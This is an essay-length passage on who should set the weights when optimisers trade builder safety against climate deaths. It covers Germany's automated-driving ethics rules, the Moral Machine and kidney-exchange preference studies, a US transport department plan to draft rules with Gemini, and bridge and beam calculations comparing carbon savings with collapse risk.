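A design carries the same seal whether the engineer worked independently or deferred to the machine, but deferring could let more dangerous mistakes through. As a rough calculation, suppose an optimiser makes a dangerous mistake in one design out of every 100. An engineer who works independently and catches 80% of the mistakes lets two bad designs through in every 1,000, while one who defers to the machine and catches only 20% lets through eight.

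Companies can make the engineer's check more effective. She could write down her own estimate before she sees the optimiser's answer, and the company could plant a few deliberate errors to find out how many she catches. She also needs enough time, and the power to refuse without losing her job. If she has twenty minutes to approve a design that she can't check, she is in what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". She takes the blame for a system that she didn't design and can't control, much as the front of a car absorbs the impact of a crash. The company is more to blame than she is, because it gave her so little time.

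## The case for letting machines calculate on terms that people set

People can take a middle position between trusting the optimiser with the whole decision and not using it at all. They do their main work before the program runs, because an engineer who gets twenty minutes to approve a finished design comes in too late. They decide what to count, how much each thing matters and what limits on risk must hold, and the machine searches for the best option within those terms.

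For the barrage, the terms could fit on one line. Let $D_b$ be the expected deaths among builders, $D_c$ the expected deaths from warming, and *r* each builder's risk of death over the whole project. The program looks for the schedule that minimises

$$D_c + \lambda D_b \quad\text{subject to}\quad r \le r_{\max}.$$

People supply λ, the number of climate deaths that count for as much as one builder's death, and the limit $r_{\max}$. Somebody who weighs every death equally sets λ at 1. The slower schedule saves 0.8 builders and causes about 113 climate deaths, so the program will choose it only if λ is above about 141. Bressler's newer estimate lowers the threshold to about 85. Committee members who favour different values between 1 and 50 will therefore get the same schedule, which makes agreement easier.

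The limit can matter more than the weight. Each builder runs a risk of about 16 in 100,000 on the faster schedule and 8 in 100,000 on the slower one. A limit of 10 in 100,000 would rule out the faster schedule whatever the value of λ, and a limit of 20 in 100,000 would allow both. The Health and Safety Executive has long treated 1 in 1,000 a year as roughly the highest risk that any large group of workers should have to tolerate. That is about fifty times the yearly risk on the faster schedule, so it would allow both schedules.

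This arrangement answers some of the objections to machine decisions, since a person chose λ and others can ask her why. The program can also report how many deaths a limit would lead to elsewhere. The committee should know that tightening $r_{\max}$ from 20 to 10 means accepting about 113 of them. But builders and farmers would pick very different values, and the formula doesn't help decide whose to use.

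### Germany's rules for driverless cars

Germany asked a panel of experts to set the terms for driverless cars. According to Traffic Technology Today, former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio chaired the transport minister's commission, whose 14 members included engineers, philosophers, theologians and lawyers. Its report, BMVI's *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains twenty rules. Under these rules, the state should license automated cars only if they do less harm than human drivers, and the cars should avoid accidents wherever possible. If a crash is unavoidable, protecting people takes priority over property, and the software may not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, according to iMOVE's summary.

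The ninth rule, which matters most for tradeoffs, forbids offsetting victims against one another but says that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. It also forbids people who help create traffic risks from sacrificing those who don't. The eighth rule says that a genuine choice between one life and another depends too much on the situation for anyone to write a standard answer.

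The two halves of the ninth rule seem to conflict. In *World’s first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, published by the Technical University of Munich, an interviewer asked a member of the commission about a ruling by Germany's constitutional court that the state may not shoot down a hijacked plane, even to save a larger number of people on the ground. He answered that the people on the plane are real and can be identified, while a programmer reduces casualties without knowing who the victims will be.

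The commission's fuller reasoning resembles Frick's argument about the vaccine. Suppose a car must hit either one pedestrian or five, and you know only that you will be one of the six. Your chance of survival is five in six if the car spares the five and one in six if it spares the one. So before anyone knows where they will be standing, programming the car to spare the five is in everyone's interest.

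That works for the programmer, but the car still has to carry out the rule on a particular street. Its cameras detect one man on the left and five people on the right, and it steers left. The man may feel that the car has offset his life against the others', even though the programmer had never met him. The commission did not fully agree about such cases and recommended more research. In 2021 the German parliament wrote the less disputed part of the commission's recommendations into the Road Traffic Act, which gives human life the highest priority and forbids weighing lives by personal characteristics.

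The barrage falls between the commission's two categories. Nobody can identify the victims of either schedule, so the ban on offsetting doesn't clearly apply. But the argument for general programming depends on everyone's risk going down, and the faster schedule raises the builders' risk to lower other people's. The rule about uninvolved people favors the faster schedule, because a farmer in Niger has much less to do with the project than anyone on the site.

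### Forty million answers

Unlike the commission, which consulted experts, Edmond Awad and colleagues collected opinions from anyone with an internet connection. Visitors to their website, the *Moral Machine*, judged whom a driverless car should spare when its brakes fail. They saw 13 crashes and chose between two outcomes for each, such as hitting two elderly pedestrians or swerving into a barrier and killing the two children in the car. The researchers varied nine features, including the number of people, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing legally. *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018) reported about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

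Because the website combined the features at random, the researchers could estimate the effect of each one separately. Visitors spared young characters 49 percentage points more often than old ones, averaged over everything else in the scene. Their other two strong preferences were for saving people over pets and more lives over fewer.

The countries fell into three broad clusters. Visitors from the Eastern cluster, which included Japan and Saudi Arabia, favoured sparing the young much less than others did. Those from the Southern cluster, mostly in Latin America, favoured it more, and also had stronger preferences for sparing women and fit people. People in more individualistic countries put more weight on the number of lives saved, and those in countries with wider income gaps made a sharper distinction between people of high and low status. A manufacturer that followed local opinion would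 have to program its cars differently for some countries.

Awad and his colleagues pointed out that the preference for the young also clashes with the German rules. A programmer could hardly satisfy both. I don't think forty million online responses show that the commission was wrong.

Most of the visitors who gave their details were men in their twenties or thirties who had been to college, and none of them was at risk. The format also forced visitors to choose between the two parties. When Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray let people say that a car should treat both parties equally, most preferred that to choosing by sex, fitness or status.

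### Learning a model of each person

An engineer can turn each person's answers into a model that votes for them, rather than report average opinions. Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues did this in 2018 with Moral Machine data from 1.3 million people. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues tried a more careful version in *WeBuildAI* (2019), working with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that collects surplus food and decides which local organisation gets each donation. The people involved wanted different things. For example, a volunteer driver may prefer a short trip, while a food bank in a poor district may want the driver to go further.

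The researchers first asked donors, volunteers, recipients and staff to choose between pairs of possible recipients, described by features such as distance, poverty rate and the time since their last donation. From dozens of answers, a program estimated how much each feature mattered to that person. If $x_A$ and $x_B$ list the features of two recipients and θ lists the person's weights, the chance that she prefers A is

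$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\big(\theta\cdot(x_A - x_B)\big),$$

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose A is one unit poorer than B and one unit further away, and she gives poverty a weight of 0.8 and distance a weight of −0.3. The difference is 0.5, so the model expects her to choose A about 69% of the time.

Participants could also write their own scoring rules, compare them with the learned model, and pick whichever represented them better. When a donation came in, each person's model ranked the possible recipients. The system combined the rankings with a *Borda count*, which gives a recipient no points for last place, one for second to last, and so on. A staff member then saw a short list of the highest scorers, with an explanation, and made the final choice. In a test on past donations, the method sent more food to poorer areas than the staff had, without much extra driving.

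The participants also had to decide how much each group's votes should count. They gave the largest share to the charity's staff, who knew the most about the whole operation. That seems sensible for food donations, but builders might be less willing to give most of the votes on their schedule to the company's managers.

### Breaking ties between kidney patients

In a kidney exchange, strangers' lives depend on how people set the weights in the matching program. A patient may have a willing donor whose kidney doesn't match, so hospitals arrange swaps in which two patients each receive a kidney from the other's donor. The program searches the pool for the set of swaps that produces the most transplants. Often several sets tie and the program picks one arbitrarily, so some patients miss out on a kidney only because of how the code happens to be written.

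Rachel Freedman and colleagues proposed letting the public break these ties. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), they first asked people which facts about a patient should matter, and chose three that came up often. They then made up eight patients who were 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. Finally, they asked 289 people to choose between the two patients in each of the 28 possible pairs.

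A standard statistical method, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the choices into a score *p* for each kind of patient, so that

$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i+p_j}.$$

People would prefer a patient with a score of 1 to one with a score of 0.25 about 80% of the time. The program uses the scores only after it has found the largest possible number of transplants. Among the plans that achieve that number, it picks the one whose recipients have the highest total score. A plan with ten transplants is therefore always chosen over one with nine, however the public feels about the patients. In simulations, using the scores left the number of transplants unchanged but gave more of them to young, healthy people who drank little.

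Freedman and her colleagues offered the weights as a demonstration and did not recommend them for hospitals. Hospitals have good reasons to be cautious. A heavy drinker may be ill with an addiction, and a man of 70 has as much reason as anyone to want to live. A hospital that accepted the German commission's view of personal features could not use these weights. *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), by Kyle Boerstler and colleagues, found that people sometimes answer the same kidney question differently on different days.

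The order of the two steps limits the damage that bad weights can do. If the barrage's planners copied that order, they would minimise total deaths first and use the public's weights only to break a tie. But the schedules are about 112 deaths apart, so the program would choose the faster one without using the weights. Putting the total first is itself a choice of values, one that builders and contractualists would dispute.

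### A vote on the barrage

Suppose the groups instead vote on three options. *Delay* is the slower schedule, *rush* is the faster one, and *redesign* is a smaller barrage that is cheaper and fairly safe to build but generates a tenth less power. The builders prefer whatever is safest for them. People exposed to climate change want the full barrage as soon as possible, and they prefer even a delay to a redesign. The smaller barrage would avoid 100,000 fewer tonnes of carbon dioxide each year, so after five years it would have led to as many deaths as the delay. Taxpayers want to save money, and they would rather rush than pay for six idle months.

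| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builders | Delay | Redesign | Rush |
| People exposed to climate change | Rush | Delay | Redesign |
| Taxpayers | Redesign | Rush | Delay |

If each group has one vote, delay beats redesign, redesign beats rush, and rush beats delay, each by two to one. Every option loses to another, although each group's own ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. A program that kept switching to whichever option a majority preferred would never stop.

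The company could hold two rounds of voting, with the winner of the first facing the remaining option. If the first round is delay against redesign, delay wins and then loses to rush. If it is redesign against rush, delay wins overall, and if it is rush against delay, redesign wins overall. The option left out of the first round always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the schedule without voting.

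A Borda count doesn't help, because each option gets three points. Unequal votes would break the tie. If one group has 40% of the votes and the other two have 30% each, the largest group gets its first choice, whichever group it is. Giving each person one vote would make the people exposed to climate change the largest group by far, and they would choose to rush. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can avoid every problem of this kind. Any method that handles all possible rankings and respects unanimous preferences must either let one voter's preferences always prevail or let the choice between two options depend on how people rank a third.

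Rankings also leave out how much each person has at stake. A builder who ranks delay first avoids a risk thousands of times larger than the risk most bystanders would avoid by rushing, while a taxpayer may be saving a few pounds. A single score with a weight such as λ takes the stakes into account and can't produce a cycle, because numbers can always be put in order, but the groups would then argue over the value of λ.

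### How engineers argue about it

Engineers could claim the right to set the weight, because they know which options are feasible and how structures fail. They are also changing their minds about what they owe to people outside the building. Until this year, under the 2017 version of the profession's joint statement of ethics, published by the Engineering Council, British engineers were supposed to "hold paramount the health and safety of others". Its replacement, the Engineering Council and Royal Academy of Engineering's *Statement of Ethical Principles for the engineering profession* (2026), makes this "a leading priority". The new wording leaves room for a designer to accept a slightly higher risk of collapse to save carbon, which the old wording, taken literally, ruled out unless "others" included the people whom the carbon would kill.

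The 2026 statement also tells engineers to avoid shifting risks to future generations, distant places or supply chains, which is close to what the farmer in Niger would ask for. But this duty applies only "as far as is reasonably practicable", the same flexible phrase that governs employers, while the duty to protect health and safety has no such qualification. The statement offers its principles as guidance and disclaims any "simple measures for decision making", so nobody could program it into an optimiser. IStructE's *Guidance on ethics* (2026) asks structural engineers to be "explicit about the values already embedded in our technical work", which they would certainly be doing if they chose a value for λ.

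The institutions had been working on these questions for some time. Lawlor and Morley (2017) argued that a profession that claims to regulate itself, with duties to the public and future generations, ought to make a declaration on climate action. In 2025 *The Structural Engineer*, IStructE's magazine, published several articles on the subject. One of them, *Breaking the silence* (MacDonald, 2025), discussed the ethical questions that engineers should ask about cutting embodied carbon. That spring, IStructE and the Institution of Civil Engineers held four roundtables to ask which of today's climate dilemmas would be ethically or legally unacceptable by 2035, and they presented the results in July (ICE, 2025).

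ICE reports that the answers included overengineering by default, a cautious preference for traditional materials, and procurement rules that do little to encourage low-carbon ones. Some engineers felt isolated when they objected. Paula McMahon, an ICE trustee, wanted to collect further findings, hoping to turn some of them into law. The institutions already support a change to the building regulations that would require firms to report embodied carbon. Arnold (2025) presented the findings to the wider profession in *What will no longer be OK?*.

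The roundtables are good evidence of what troubles engineers, but weaker evidence of what is right. ICE and IStructE's *Guidance notes for delivering your own Rethinking engineering ethics* defines "ethically unacceptable" as something people generally wouldn't be willing to do because it would go against their moral standards. This definition is about what people accept, and the roundtables were a forecast of what people will accept in 2035. The participants were asset owners, designers and contractors. Labourers and people in the countries most exposed to warming might have produced a different list.

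IStructE's advice on individual cases puts a lot of trust in the engineer. In one of its *Example ethical scenarios*, politicians want to wait three months before closing a dangerous bridge for repair. The ethics panel tells the engineer not to give in, because public safety is paramount "regardless of political pressure". It suggests agreeing on restricted use of the bridge, and perhaps resigning and alerting the authorities. This advice is sound when the dispute is about whether the bridge will fall down, because the engineer knows more about that than the politicians do, but she has no such advantage in deciding how many deaths abroad justify a risk at home.

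Another scenario shows why the people at risk might want a say. An engineer discovers that an occupied tall building could collapse in a 50-year wind, one with a 1 in 50 chance of occurring each year. If such a wind would certainly bring it down, the yearly risk is about 2,000 times the Joint Committee on Structural Safety's target for an ordinary office. The panel rejects doing nothing. It also rejects telling the client to evacuate until the building is stronger, arguing that this doesn't address the imminent risk. The remaining option is to strengthen the building "in as discreet a manner as possible". The occupants would remain at serious risk, which the engineer, the client and the insurers had discussed without them.

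Some engineers doubt they can decide alone when a project would affect too many people to build. Chan, a civil engineer writing on ICE's website, imagines a project that would affect a village of 20 people, then 1,000, then a million, and then people two or three countries away. He admits he doesn't know where he would stop, and most of the colleagues he has asked say that if they don't build it, somebody else will.

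### Who else should choose

Regulators and code committees can at least apply one answer everywhere. If each firm set its own λ, builders on neighbouring sites would have different protection for no good reason. Regulators in a democracy also answer to elected politicians, although this makes the values they set less stable. The American safety commission, for example, doubled the value it put on a child's life in 2024 and dropped the policy two years later. A code committee is steadier, but few of the people whose safety depends on the failure probabilities it sets have heard of it.

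The builders have the strongest claim to be consulted, because each of them faces the largest risk and they know things about the site that no model includes. A scaffolder may know that the night shift is dangerous mainly because of poor lighting, which would cost little to fix. British regulations already require the principal contractor to consult workers about health and safety. Giving them a veto over the schedule would be much harder to defend, since they could use it to protect themselves even if far more people elsewhere would die as a result.

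Voters are a natural choice for setting a national value because they pay for public projects and can remove the government that approves them. But British voters are only a small part of the population that a British barrage affects. A majority could set λ at 200 and leave people in Niger to bear the consequences. Nobody has worked out how to give a vote to somebody born in 2080, either. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner who advises public bodies and reviews how well they consider future generations, but the commissioner can't overrule their decisions.

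The terms need to protect people who can't take part in setting them. A government could, for example, require analysts to count deaths abroad at the same rate as deaths at home, and to publish the number of climate deaths beside the cost of every large project. It would then have to defend any departure from equal weight (λ = 1) in public. These rules would give foreigners and future people more protection than they have now, though less than a vote would, and a later government could abolish them.

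The software's developer has the weakest claim to set the terms but may still have a lot of influence over them. With an ordinary optimiser, the developer supplies the search method and the customer supplies λ. But a language model's developer has already shaped its answers by choosing the training text, the people who rate its replies and the written guidance on how it should behave. Such models' answers to kidney allocation and Moral Machine dilemmas already lean in particular directions. If an official asks one to suggest a reasonable value for λ, the number she gets may reflect the developer's choices, even though neither she nor the developer decided what it should be.

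A fair arrangement would probably divide the work. Engineers would estimate the risks and find the options, and builders would help decide how the company protects and pays them. An elected government would decide how to weigh deaths in one group against deaths in another, starting from the presumption that every death counts equally, and would set a firm limit on how much risk anyone may bear. The groups would still disagree about the limit, but they would know who had set it and how to get it changed.

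### Twenty minutes with Gemini

In January 2026, however, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation, which publishes the American value of a statistical life (VSL), intended to draft safety regulations with Google's language model Gemini. More than 100 employees had attended a demonstration the previous December. One of them recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing a regulation. He typed in a topic, and Gemini produced something that looked like a proposed rule, though it seemed to lack the text that would become law.

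Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, wanted a rule to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, and said getting the draft out of Gemini shouldn't take more than 20 minutes. According to notes of the meeting, he told colleagues, "We want good enough," and said they didn't need a perfect rule, or even a very good one.

Speed matters when a rule saves lives. If a new rail standard would prevent ten deaths a year, finishing it a year sooner saves ten people. The same argument favours opening the barrage on time. Much official prose is also repetitive, and a model that drafts the routine parts could leave experts more time for the hard ones. Bridget Dooling, who studies administrative law at Ohio State University, told ProPublica that it would make sense to try the tools, but with a lot of scepticism.

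Safety rules contain tradeoffs in places that look routine. Suppose a draft tells pipeline companies to inspect their pipes every seven years, though inspecting them every five years would prevent more explosions and cost more. An official who had chosen seven could explain why, but if Gemini wrote seven and a tired lawyer left it in, nobody would have made that choice. An agency uses a rule's preamble to explain why it chose one limit over another, yet the presenter reportedly dismissed most of what goes into preambles as "word salad".

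Staff would still check the drafts, and one employee understood the plan to mean that their job would be proofreading the machine's work. The radiologists who followed wrong suggestions from a supposed AI system show how unreliable such checks can be. The department's workforce of 57,000 has also shrunk by nearly 4,000, including more than 100 lawyers, since Trump returned to office. Mike Horton, its former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having "a high school intern" write the rules and warned that people would get hurt.

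Critics outside the department soon objected. Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, challenged the plan on legal grounds. American agencies must base their rules on reasoned decisions, and an official probably cannot give the reasons for a choice she never noticed. Public Citizen, a consumer group, warned that Gemini could fill the rules with invented information that nobody had checked.

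By the time ProPublica published its report, the department had used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule that was still unpublished. Unless officials record which limits they chose themselves, passengers who read the final rule won't be able to tell whether a person decided how much risk they should run.

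## Does saving carbon really require accepting more deaths?

The people who set an optimiser's terms have to weigh one group's deaths against another's only when no option is better for both groups. An option is *dominated* if another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Suppose two bridges cost the same, and one emits less carbon and is no more likely to collapse. People who add up deaths and people who compare individual complaints would both choose that bridge. So would any optimiser that counts deaths from emissions and from collapses, whatever value of λ its users had picked.

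How often designers have to choose between carbon and safety is therefore an engineering question, and few engineers have studied it. The most direct evidence comes from Liu and colleagues' work on a concrete bridge, and they found no earlier study of this kind.

### Eighteen versions of one bridge

The researchers began with a two-span concrete road bridge designed for a failure probability of 1 in a million a year. Making the materials for its superstructure, the part that rests on the supports, emits about 177 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. They then varied the cross-section, the materials, the target reliability and the thickness of concrete over the steel, for a total of 18 designs including the original.

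Six of the designs accept a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 a year, and all six emit less than the original. One design aims for 1 in 10 million and emits more. On this evidence, lower reliability does save carbon. Scenario 16 stands out because it cuts emissions by more than 40%, but that saving doesn't come from lower reliability alone. Besides accepting the higher failure probability, the design makes the deck 20 cm shallower and uses high-strength steel and a cement called LC3, in which limestone and calcined clay replace some of the carbon-intensive clinker.

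Other designs save carbon and keep the failure probability at 1 in a million by using either LC3 or a commercial cement based on the same technology, or by using high-strength steel. Making the deck 20 cm shallower saves concrete, but the deck then needs 75% more ordinary reinforcement to carry the same load. With high-strength steel, it needs only 40% more. The lifetime costs of the designs were within about 5% of one another, although Liu and colleagues had to assume prices for materials not yet on the market.

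One of the cheapest improvements is to add 5 mm to the cover, the layer of concrete between the steel reinforcement and the surface. The cover slows the salt that makes the steel rust.

| Cover | Emissions from making the materials (tonnes) | Expected life (years) | Emissions per year of life (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 mm | 175 | 100 | 1.78 |
| 45 mm (original) | 177 | 135 | 1.35 |
| 50 mm | 180 | 175 | 1.06 |

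The thicker cover lowers yearly emissions by about a fifth, even after counting repairs. It offsets its extra carbon if the bridge stays in use about four years longer than the original would have lasted. But if a road authority demolishes the bridge after sixty years to widen the road, the extra carbon will have brought no benefit.

The model is simple, and Liu and colleagues call its results preliminary. It leaves out the foundations and counts emissions from materials, repairs and replacement, but not from transport, site work or demolition. The modelled bridge fails only when traffic puts more tension on the ordinary reinforcing steel than it can bear. The model assumes that the prestressing cables, which engineers tighten to squeeze the concrete, carry only the bridge's own weight. Real cables have some strength to spare, so a real bridge would probably be safer than the modelled one.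 Current codes and guidelines forbid some of the 18 designs.

### Forty tonnes

Liu and colleagues don't count lives, but their figures allow a rough count. Suppose the bridge stands for 100 years and a collapse would kill ten people. Relaxing the target from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 adds

$$\left(\frac{1}{100{,}000}-\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}\right)\times 100 = 0.0009$$

expected collapses, or 0.009 deaths. At Bressler's central rate of 226 deaths per million tonnes, the weaker bridge prevents as many deaths as it causes only if it saves

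$$\frac{0.009}{226/1{,}000{,}000} \approx 40 \text{ tonnes}.$$

That is more than a fifth of the 177 tonnes, and taking steel out of the basic design can't save that much. Solving the study's equation for the strength of the reinforcement shows that a bridge ten times as likely to fail needs only about 14% less steel. Even if that steel accounted for all 177 tonnes, removing 14% of it would save only about 25 tonnes. If it accounted for 30%, which is more believable for a concrete bridge, the saving would be about seven tonnes.

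Scenario 16 saves much more, at least 71 tonnes, but the designer could use its cement, steel and shallower deck without accepting a weaker bridge. Restoring the original reliability would take extra steel equal to about a fifth of the reinforcement in the basic design, which would add about ten tonnes on the same 30% assumption. The table shows the expected deaths from a thousand such bridges over 100 years.

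| Design | Emissions per bridge (tonnes) | Deaths from collapse | Deaths from warming | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 177 | 1 | 40 | 41 |
| Scenario 16 | 106 | 10 | 24 | 34 |
| Scenario 16's materials with the original reliability | 116 | 1 | 26 | 27 |

If the first two designs were the only options, an aggregationist would choose scenario 16 because it saves seven lives, while a contractualist might side with the drivers, who would each run ten times the risk of a collapse. Both would prefer the third design to the other two. An optimiser set to minimise carbon, with 1 in 100,000 as its only safety limit, would still choose scenario 16 because it emits ten tonnes less than the third design. That choice would prevent two deaths from warming but cause nine more from collapses.

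The 40 tonnes depends on how many people a collapse would kill, at roughly four tonnes per death. The 2018 collapse of the Ponte Morandi in Genoa killed 43 people. With that many people at risk, the weaker design would have to save about 171 tonnes, nearly all of the basic design's emissions. On a farm track where a collapse would kill at most one person, it would have to save only four tonnes, so seven tonnes' worth of steel would be worth removing. The Joint Committee on Structural Safety already accepts higher failure probabilities for minor structures, and saving carbon is another reason for designers to use them.

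By the same calculation, making the bridge much safer would also lead to more deaths. Tightening the target to 1 in 10 million would prevent only 0.0009 deaths over the century, about as many as four tonnes of emissions would cause. But it would take about 14% more reinforcement, which would emit about seven tonnes on the same assumption. So if the materials stay the same and a collapse would kill ten people, the original target leads to fewer deaths than a target ten times looser or ten times stricter.

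### Beams that are safer than the code asks

Design codes can waste steel too. The Eurocodes, Europe's common design rules, give engineers a few standard safety factors to cover uncertainty about loads and materials. The factors are easy to use, but they make some structural members far safer than others.

To measure the waste, researchers designed 77 steel floor beams for homes and offices twice, first to the Eurocodes and then to minimise expected lifetime cost, which included about €2.8 million for each death in a collapse. The optimised beams used about 7% less steel on average, and up to 11% less. A few used more, because the standard safety factors had left them weaker than the optimum.

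The Eurocode beams had yearly failure probabilities between about 1 in 1.3 million and 1 in 50 million. For the optimised beams, the range was about 1 in 470,000 to 1 in 3.5 million, which was close to the code's target or safer. Much of the extra steel therefore provided more safety than the code required. But removing it made most of the beams more likely to fail, in one case by a factor of 65, so this differs from a change of cement that doesn't affect the risk.

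Accepting a higher risk of collapse to save carbon can still save lives overall. Suppose a beam's failure probability rises from 1 in 50 million to 1 in 3.5 million a year, the beam stands for fifty years, and its collapse would kill one person. That adds about 0.000013 expected deaths. At Bressler's central rate, saving 59 kg of carbon dioxide prevents the same number. This means saving about 26 kg of steel, at the typical British figure of 2.3 kg of emissions per kilogram. With the average saving of 7%, any beam heavier than about 370 kg saves enough, and a twelve-metre floor beam usually weighs more than that. A similar calculation for the bridge found a net loss of life because its initial risk was much higher, so multiplying that risk by ten added far more deaths.

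An aggregationist would accept the lighter beam. But a contractualist who compared one office worker with one bystander would keep the extra few kilograms of steel, because the worker's added risk, though tiny, is far larger than the risk that 59 kg of carbon dioxide poses to any one bystander.

Code committees could avoid some of that disagreement by requiring much less steel in the strongest beams and slightly more in the weakest, which could reduce both emissions and collapses. The weakest of the 77 Eurocode beams is about forty times as likely to fail as the strongest. Separate safety factors for snow, wind and floor loads would also help, as would better data on how heavily people load modern floors. The savings depend on such details. When the researchers reduced the assumed uncertainty in calculating a load's effects from 10% to 7.5%, the average saving in steel rose from 7% to 12%.

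### The bolts at the bottom of the crane

The Institution of Structural Engineers' safety panel accepts in *Lean but safe* (2021) that padding a design "just in case" is misguided, and reports that a few per cent of overstress is rarely the main cause of a failure. The panel is more concerned about what designers overlook when they trim a structure. Several tower cranes have collapsed because the bolts at the bottom of the mast pulled out, and bigger bolts would have added very little carbon.

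The panel also wants designers to think about how a structure will fail. Part of the Pipers Row car park in Wolverhampton gave way suddenly in 1997. A concrete beam is less dangerous if its reinforcement stretches before the concrete crushes, because people may then see it sagging and get out. To ensure that order, the designer has to leave some of the concrete's strength unused. An optimiser that counts unused strength as waste will remove it unless someone has written a constraint against sudden failure. The bridge model has no such constraint because it includes only one way to fail.

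Some real buildings are also weaker than intended. The panel cites American work in which most of the buildings examined were stronger than necessary, but a quarter were significantly below strength. It also cites an estimate that the construction industry spends 23% of its turnover on correcting errors. Adding steel to every building to protect the weak quarter would be wasteful, and removing it from every building would make that quarter more dangerous. More time to check designs would improve safety and save carbon, and the checking itself would produce almost no emissions, though clients would have to pay for it.

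The panel adds that a collapse wastes the carbon in the structure. This matters very little when collapses are rare. The weaker bridge's 0.0009 expected collapses would waste about 0.16 tonnes, compared with the 40 tonnes needed to make up for the deaths. Poor detailing wastes more, because a structure that rots or rusts may need replacing decades early even if it never collapses.

New materials are harder to judge. The panel warns that engineers are still learning how modern timber buildings behave in a fire, and its advice to remember "unknown unknowns" applies to new cements as well. If a new cement saves 30 tonnes per bridge but raises the yearly probability of collapse by 7 in a million, the extra deaths cancel the benefit. No laboratory could measure such a small change directly, so engineers have to understand how the material ages and fails. That takes time, but Liu and colleagues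 want industry to approve new materials faster. The panel's caution and the call for faster approval are both reasonable, and a committee can partly satisfy both by allowing a new cement first where a failure would hurt few people.

Keeping an old building avoids most of the emissions from a new one, but the old one may not meet modern standards. The student poster *How Safe Should Existing Structures Be?*, by Sørensen, Nørgaard and Skov, calculates how reliable an existing structure must be before leaving it alone costs less than strengthening it. For the timber floor and concrete beam they tested, strengthening to the standard for new buildings cost at most about 4.5% more than the cheapest upgrade, so the conflict between saving carbon and safety was mild.

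They also found that typical carbon prices were too low to have much effect on the best safety target. The prices may be that low because they leave out most of the deaths from warming. When Bressler added deaths from temperature to his economic model, the estimated damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide rose from $37 to $258. An optimiser that used the lower figure would give almost no weight to those deaths when choosing steel.

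### Other estimates of deaths per tonne

The break-even of 40 tonnes depends on one disputed number, so the table repeats the bridge calculation with other values. Two rows use Bressler's newer model, and another uses the 1,000-ton rule set out in *The Human Cost of Anthropogenic Global Warming* (Parncutt, 2019).

| Estimate | Deaths per million tonnes | Tonnes the weaker bridge must save |
|---|---|---|
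| Bressler, high estimate | 678 | 13 |
| Newer model, people stay as vulnerable to heat as now | 394 | 23 |
| Parncutt | 270 | 33 |
| Bressler, central estimate, 4.1 °C by 2100 | 226 | 40 |
| Newer model, people become less vulnerable as they grow richer | 137 | 66 |
| Bressler, central estimate, 2.4 °C by 2100 | 107 | 84 |
| Bressler, low estimate | −171 | No saving is enough |

Removing 14% of the reinforcement is a bad trade in nearly every row. To save even 13 tonnes that way, the reinforcement would have to account for more than half of the bridge's emissions. In the bottom row, cutting emissions itself leads to more deaths, so the weaker bridge adds deaths both by being weaker and by emitting less. The case for low-carbon cement also disappears in that row, at least if we count only deaths from heat and cold. The result for the lighter floor beam depends more on which row we use. If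 the world holds warming to 2.4 °C, the beam has to save about 54 kg of steel, instead of 26, to be a good trade.

ProPublica reports that experts expect emissions to end up between Bressler's two paths. Grover-Kopec, Carleton and Greenstone (2026) likewise assume about 3 °C of warming by 2100 under current policies in their Climate Impact Lab report, *Human Health*. At Bressler's central rates, the weaker bridge would then have to save somewhere between 40 and 84 tonnes.

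The Lab's new projections for 2050 agree fairly well with Bressler's. Grover-Kopec and colleagues expect a net 1.4 extra deaths a year per 100,000 people, or about 135,000 worldwide, at 2.1 °C above pre-industrial temperatures. Bressler's model gives around 100,000 a year for warming below 2 °C, and over four million at 4 °C. The Lab's figure would be 10.7 per 100,000 if people grew no richer and so could not afford more protection. Risk also shifts between countries, with Niger's death rate rising by 68 per 100,000 and rates in Scandinavia falling by more than 70.

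The report's totals are not entirely consistent. It gives 39,000 extra deaths a year in richer countries, but its population-weighted average for high-income groups shows the death rate falling. The discrepancy is too small to eliminate the gap between rich and poor countries, but the report's statement that ten times as many people will die in poorer countries warrants some caution.

Estimates of current deaths are also improving. The Lancet Countdown, an annual review of climate and health, now estimates how many heat deaths climate change causes. According to Hindustan Times' *How climate crisis is hurting India more than the world*, the Countdown's October 2026 report links heat to 710,000 deaths in 2023 and attributes 71.5% of them, or about 508,000, to climate change. The Pulse of NH's *Climate change is a ‘global health emergency’ and the harms are accelerating* gives an average of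 more than 540,000 heat deaths a year from 2016 to 2023, with 68% due to climate change. That is roughly 370,000 a year, more than twice the World Health Organization's old figure for climate deaths. But this estimate doesn't subtract the deaths from cold that warming prevents, so it can't be compared directly with the Lab's net figure, and it doesn't give a rate per tonne.

Baldassare, Lute and colleagues (2025), in *Even Small Companies Can Save Lives by Reducing Emissions*, modelled the effect of climate pledges by 3,084 companies. If every company kept its pledge, together they would prevent about 4.4 million temperature-related deaths by 2100, and more than 92% of them would each save at least one life. The result supports counting a few tonnes from one bridge, since cutting emissions saves lives even if the world misses its temperature targets. It does less to confirm Bressler's death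 rate, because Baldassare and colleagues used a curve adapted from his work. They also assume that people will respond to heat as they did in the past, although more air conditioning would prevent some deaths.

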